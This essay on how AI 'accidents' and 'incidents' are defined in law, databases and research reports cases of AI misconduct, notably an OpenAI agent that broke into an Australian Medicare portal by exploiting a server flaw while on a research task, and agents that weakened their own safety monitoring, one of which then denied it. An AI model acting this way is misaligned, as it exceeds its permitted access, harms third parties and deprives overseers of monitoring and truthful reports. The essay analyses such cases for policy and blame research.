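New York adopted California's definition in its RAISE Act. An earlier version of the Act tied safety incidents to critical harm, which meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. The adopted definition therefore also covers much smaller events and, through its fourth clause, some that have not harmed anyone.

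| Definition | Does intent matter? | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | No | No, a near harm is enough |
| OECD: "AI incident" | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Not mentioned | Yes |
| California and New York: "critical safety incident" | No human intent to harm needed | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer |

### Is the category too broad to help prevention?

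AI incidents include car crashes, voice-cloning frauds and unjust benefit decisions, which have little in common except AI. A list of them does not by itself suggest what to research. Amodei and colleagues' categories of accident each suggested a line of research because they were based on what had gone wrong in the design.

Paeth and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a collection is only as useful for prevention as the information editors attach to each record. One scheme labels each incident with the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of the failure, and marks whether the cause is known or only likely. Another, from Arnold and Toner's think tank, classifies the harm. But of the more than 750 incidents in the database in 2024, only 188 had labels from the first scheme and 214 from the second. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme yet covered the whole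 database. Another limit is that most of the sources are news reports, in which several crashes involving the same model of car may look identical even if their causes differ.

Restricting the database to accidents would not solve this problem, because it would remove the frauds but still leave the crashes alongside the benefit decisions. It seems better to include all of them, as long as someone sorts them afterwards.

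The emphasis on events is a more serious limitation. Paeth and colleagues count harms to society as a whole, such as a recommendation algorithm reinforcing inequality, among the most pressing to identify but also among the hardest to analyse, because there may be no individual with a visible injury. In 2024 the editors chose to index such cases as incidents. The 2026 guide normally treats a study of a general pattern as an issue unless it identifies particular events. Structural risks are therefore hard to record as incidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe found them hard to describe as accidents too.

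### Do definitions that require harm miss warning signs?

Other industries collect warnings before anyone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international banking rules, which treat near misses as data for managing risk, and aviation, where investigators examine them without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

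Two cases in 2026 raised doubts about what the EU's definition covers. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required one, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the site was a dormant wiki. In the other case, known as "RubyGems", OpenAI filed no formal report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026,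 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It would have less need to ask if it routinely received near-miss reports.

However, near misses are hard to define objectively, as the OECD's experts found, and reporting all of them could overwhelm companies and regulators. Participants at the OECD's workshops also suggested that compulsory reporting might make companies less willing to share information voluntarily, so that fewer near misses would come to light.

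The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is a partial remedy. Hennis points out that the Code, unlike the AI Act, mentions near misses. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but this does not require them to report near misses to the regulator.

California's fourth clause goes further by naming one warning sign that developers must report. This avoids having to decide what counts as "near", but the clause is narrow, and it depends on the developer discovering the deception, which the developer couldn't do if the model completely subverted its monitoring. Still, a short list of specific warning signs looks more workable than a general duty to report near misses, and regulators could add to the list as they learn.

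### Do safety and security need separate reports?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* raises a practical difficulty with using "incident" for both security and safety failures. Conventional security reports assume that an attacker exploited a weakness and that the victim operates the system. They need information about the attacker, and the usual remedy is to patch the weakness. Safety reports more often begin with a model's own failure, such as a biased output, and the person harmed may be someone other than the operator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* therefore treats the two as different kinds of reporting. A form designed for security reports may omit the information that safety investigators most need, and vice versa.

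That is a good argument for asking different questions, but not for separate definitions of an incident. The OECD's reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, already lets people choose among causes such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. Many cases also involve both safety and security. When an attacker gets a support chatbot to hand over an account, investigators need to know how the attacker did it, as in any security breach. But the victim is a customer, not the operator, and the remedy may be to stop giving chatbots the authority to hand over accounts. The person filing the first report may not know there was an attacker. With a common category, they can report the harm at once and leave questions about intent for the investigation.

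## Real cases under both words, and what each suggests about blame

### Four cases and five definitions

The oldest of the four cases is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

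In the second case, a fraud from early 2024, criminals persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million (about US$25 million). The employee had doubts about an email asking for a secret transaction but dropped them after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

The third case began before dawn, Australian time, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got in without an account or password, by making the server carry out instructions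 sent through the public interface, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Compton's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026) reported that the prime minister expressed "extreme concern", though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

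The table follows the wording of each definition and treats each law as if it had applied at the time and place.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues: accident | Arnold and Toner: accident | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | California's SB 53: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arup fraud | No | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Medicare breach | Yes, if it did harm | Yes, if it did harm | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
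| Weakened monitoring | Only if it did harm | Only if it did harm | Probably a hazard | No | Disputed |

The two accident columns agree on every case. Both exclude the Arup fraud, although it cost its victim far more than the Medicare breach is known to have cost anyone. The Uber crash fits even the 2016 wording that requires an unexpected result. Uber's engineers had themselves switched off the emergency braking, but they were relying on the operator to brake. They accepted a risk without expecting this death, which is typical of negligence.

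The Arup fraud was a crime that someone committed with a working system, which the EU's term "incident" probably covers. To be a serious incident, the fraud must also have caused serious harm to property, and the AI Act, unlike the OECD's definition, does not specify that stolen money counts.

SB 53 leaves out both the Uber crash and the Arup fraud. The test car did not run on a frontier model. Even if the deepfake software had, the fraud fell below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

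The Medicare breach is harder to classify. If nobody suffered harm, it was a hazard under the OECD's definition. However, analysts at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had to work overnight on the flaw, and the OECD includes indirect harm, so "incident" seems the better term. SB 53's clause on losing control of a model appears to be written for such a case, but it requires a death or an injury.

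The law's clause on deception doesn't require harm, so it could cover the weakened monitoring. It is unclear whether an agent's later denial counts as using deception "to" subvert the monitoring, and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### When the system chose the act

Nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break into a government server, so any harm it did was an accident under the researchers' definition. Arnold and Toner would probably call this a failure of specification, because the agent pursued its research task in a way its operators did not want.

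The word "accident" still fits badly. The agent failed at one institution, moved on to another, found a flaw there and used it. If a junior analyst had done this, few people would call the break-in an accident, even if the employer had never intended it. In ordinary speech, whether something is an accident depends on the intention of whoever acted, not of whoever built or ran the system. This distinction made no difference for the cleaning robot of 2016, since nobody supposes that a robot means to break a vase, but it matters once software can plan and carry out an intrusion.

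Engineers can name the failure without settling whether an agent has real intentions or whether "chose" is just shorthand for a computation that ended in one action and not another. Under DeepMind's scheme, the break-in would probably count as misalignment and not as a mistake, because the reason for it lay in the model or its training. That classification is more useful than calling the break-in an accident, and it suggests limiting what the agent can reach.

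OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The company offers to help governments respond to AI behaviour "whether malicious or unintentional". Neither adjective describes this case well, because no person meant any harm, but the agent did not enter the server by accident.

A third label, "vulnerability", may have mattered more in practice. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, but an agent had already exploited this one. The label cannot explain the whole delay, because the body of the email described the access,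 and OpenAI had taken almost a month to send it after documenting the breach internally.

### How much an unintended-only definition would leave out

The best available estimate comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from other documents and sorts them by cause. It uses three categories:

- **Entity:** whether the main cause is a human, an AI system, or something else or unclear.
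- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after the system's deployment.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs a tracker, in which a language model applies these categories to the AI Incident Database. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and "about half" of them are intentional, according to its *Incident overview*. A definition limited to unintended harm would therefore exclude roughly 800 incidents. Malicious actors account for more incidents than any other risk category, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

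The proportion of intentional incidents used to be much lower. Researchers at Arnold and Toner's think tank coded 100 early incidents by hand, under a scheme that the database publishes as *CSETv0*. They judged 72 to be accidents and only 4 to be deliberate or expected, with 24 unclear. An automatic classifier later labelled 416 of 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or 42 per cent, as intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

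The people who classified the early incidents defined intent slightly differently, which may explain part of the rise. The main reason is probably the spread of tools that generate images, video and voices, which now account for around half of reported incidents. A database limited to accidents would have left out few of the early records, but it would leave out many of the recent ones.

In these counts, "intentional" does not always mean that a person misused something. Only 281 of the 988 incidents had a human as the main cause. Even if all 281 were intentional, at least 135 of the 416 intentional incidents had an AI system or something else as their main cause. Some of these may be deepfakes for which the classifier listed the software as the cause instead of the swindler. Others may be systems that did what their makers wanted, which Arnold and Toner's definition would also exclude. But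 a break-in by an AI agent could also be counted as intentional and caused by an AI system, and Arnold and Toner would call that an accident. The tracker's half may therefore somewhat overstate the share of incidents that their definition excludes.

A larger problem is that these shares cover only what people reported, not all the harm that occurred. The database relies on voluntary submissions, mostly of news stories. Journalists soon hear about a fake video of a celebrity because it circulates in public. They are less likely to hear about someone whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan, since the applicant may never learn why. This difference would inflate the intentional share. But many fraud victims are too embarrassed to tell anyone, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

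Failures inside companies are especially hard to see. Only 2 per cent of the tracker's incidents occurred before deployment, which probably reflects what companies disclose more than where failures happen. The Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, and OpenAI documented it only after reviewing billions of past runs.

The classifier also makes mistakes. The initiative reports that the classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the article behind that comparison. The figure of "about half" is enough to show that the choice of definition matters a great deal, but not that half of the harm from AI is deliberate.

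### The BMJ's ban on "accident"

Krueger's complaint that "accident" absolves developers depends partly on how the word affects readers. The full argument is that "accident" suggests nobody is at fault, so readers blame designers and institutions less, and writers should therefore avoid the word. Doctors and road-safety researchers have debated a similar claim for decades and have collected some evidence.

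In June 2001 the British Medical Journal (BMJ) banned the word "accident" where its editors judged it inappropriate. Davis and Pless (2001), in *BMJ bans "accidents"*, explained that people often take an accident to be a chance event or an "act of God", and so unavoidable, whereas most injuries are predictable and preventable. They had found the word in 1,559 of the journal's articles from the previous five years. They wanted writers to say "crash" or "unintentional drug overdose" instead, but allowed exceptions for official disease codes and some natural disasters.

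*Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001), published two weeks after the ban, describes a flood of responses from readers berating the journal for political correctness. Pless recalled in the BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013) that many editors had neglected the ban. By then the New York Police Department was also dropping "accident" from its official reports.

The ban shows what two experienced editors feared, but it is not evidence about how readers understand the word. Unlike Krueger, the editors worried mainly that "accident" would discourage prevention, and they said little about who deserved blame.

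Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, had already surveyed 943 American adults about the word. Only 26 per cent thought fate controlled accidents, and 83 per cent associated the word with preventability. The word most strongly conveyed a lack of intent, and the AI researchers use it in that sense. However, 71 per cent thought accidents could not be predicted. This gives Krueger some support, since a developer that had predicted a harm in its own tests would benefit from the impression that the harm was unpredictable.

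Later work also undermines the idea that the word "accident" makes people fatalistic. Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In all of them, most respondents thought the events were preventable, even though the questions used "accident". Two of the studies compared "accident" with "injury" and found no difference in how preventable people thought the events were. Girasek concluded that the case against the word was based "more upon conviction than evidence". People who think someone could have prevented an event can blame someone for it, although they may not.

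### Experiments on road-crash news

Testing the second premise, that readers blame people less, requires an experiment that varies the wording. In the best-known one, Tara Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people one of three accounts of a car killing a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes* describes the versions. The first used the word "accident" and focused on the pedestrian, who had been wearing dark clothing. The second used the word "crash" and described a driver striking a pedestrian. The third was similar to the second but added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths on a road with fast traffic and few streetlights.

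The driver-focused version reduced blame for the victim by 30 per cent, according to BikePGH's *From Victim Blaming to Solutions Media Tip Sheet* (2023). The experiment did not isolate the effect of the word "accident", though people sometimes cite it as evidence against the word. The focus of the sentences and the remark about clothing changed along with the noun, and any of these could have produced the effect. The remark about dark clothing seems at least as likely as the noun to make readers blame a pedestrian.

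Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people and three versions of an invented news story. The first followed typical German reporting, with the headline "Unfall" (accident). The second used "Kollision" (collision), named the driver instead of the car and used active verbs. The third added that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year. It also left out a statement that the driver had overlooked the man.

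Readers divided responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else, so that the shares came to 100 per cent:

| Average share of responsibility | "Accident", typical reporting | "Collision", focus on the driver | "Collision", with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

This experiment did not isolate the effect of the word "accident" either. The second and third stories still mentioned the "accident site", and all three groups were asked who was responsible for the "accident".

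The bottom row matters most for the argument about AI because it includes blame for the road, its designers or the authorities. Replacing the headline and rewriting the sentences moved some blame from the pedestrian to the driver, but the average share for everything else stayed at 7.5 per cent. That share rose only when the story included context. In the first group, 65 per cent of the explanations readers gave under "other" concerned the weather or surroundings, such as darkness, compared with 26 per cent in the third.

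If readers of AI news behave similarly, reporting a company's decisions would help them notice its role in a failure. An article on the Tempe crash could call it an accident and still report that Uber had switched off the emergency braking and rarely checked its operators. That would probably direct more attention to Uber than an article that said "incident" and described only an operator distracted by her phone.

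### Would "incident" assign more blame?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people judge an AI failure differently when it is called an accident or an incident. The nearest evidence is the road studies, which compared "accident" with "crash", "collision" or "injury". Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people the same story about an AI failure, changing only the noun, and asking how much blame the developer, the operator and the regulator deserve.

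Until someone does this, there is little reason to assume that "incident" would make readers more demanding. It may well sound milder. "Crash" and "injury" make clear that something bad happened, whereas an incident can be a fatal collision or a moment's alarm in a cockpit. OpenAI, which had every reason to sound restrained, called the Medicare breach an incident. Davis and Pless considered replacing "accidents" with "incidents" in general, but thought "incidents" had shortcomings too. They half-jokingly proposed "injidents" and invited readers to suggest something better.

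The first premise also confuses lack of intent with lack of fault, as Krueger's critics pointed out. A court punished the operator in Tempe for harm she did not intend. Her case also suggests that something other than the label protects institutions, because only she faced criminal charges, even though the safety board criticized the company.

The BMJ's editors also proposed naming the event and recording the intent separately, which was a better idea than the ban. They recommended a table from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with the mechanism of an injury (such as a fall or a poisoning) on one axis and the intent (unintentional, self-inflicted, inflicted by someone else or undetermined) on the other. The MIT categories do something similar for AI. Journalists can do it without a scheme by writing that a test car killed a woman, that criminals stole HK$200 million or that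 an agent broke into a government server.
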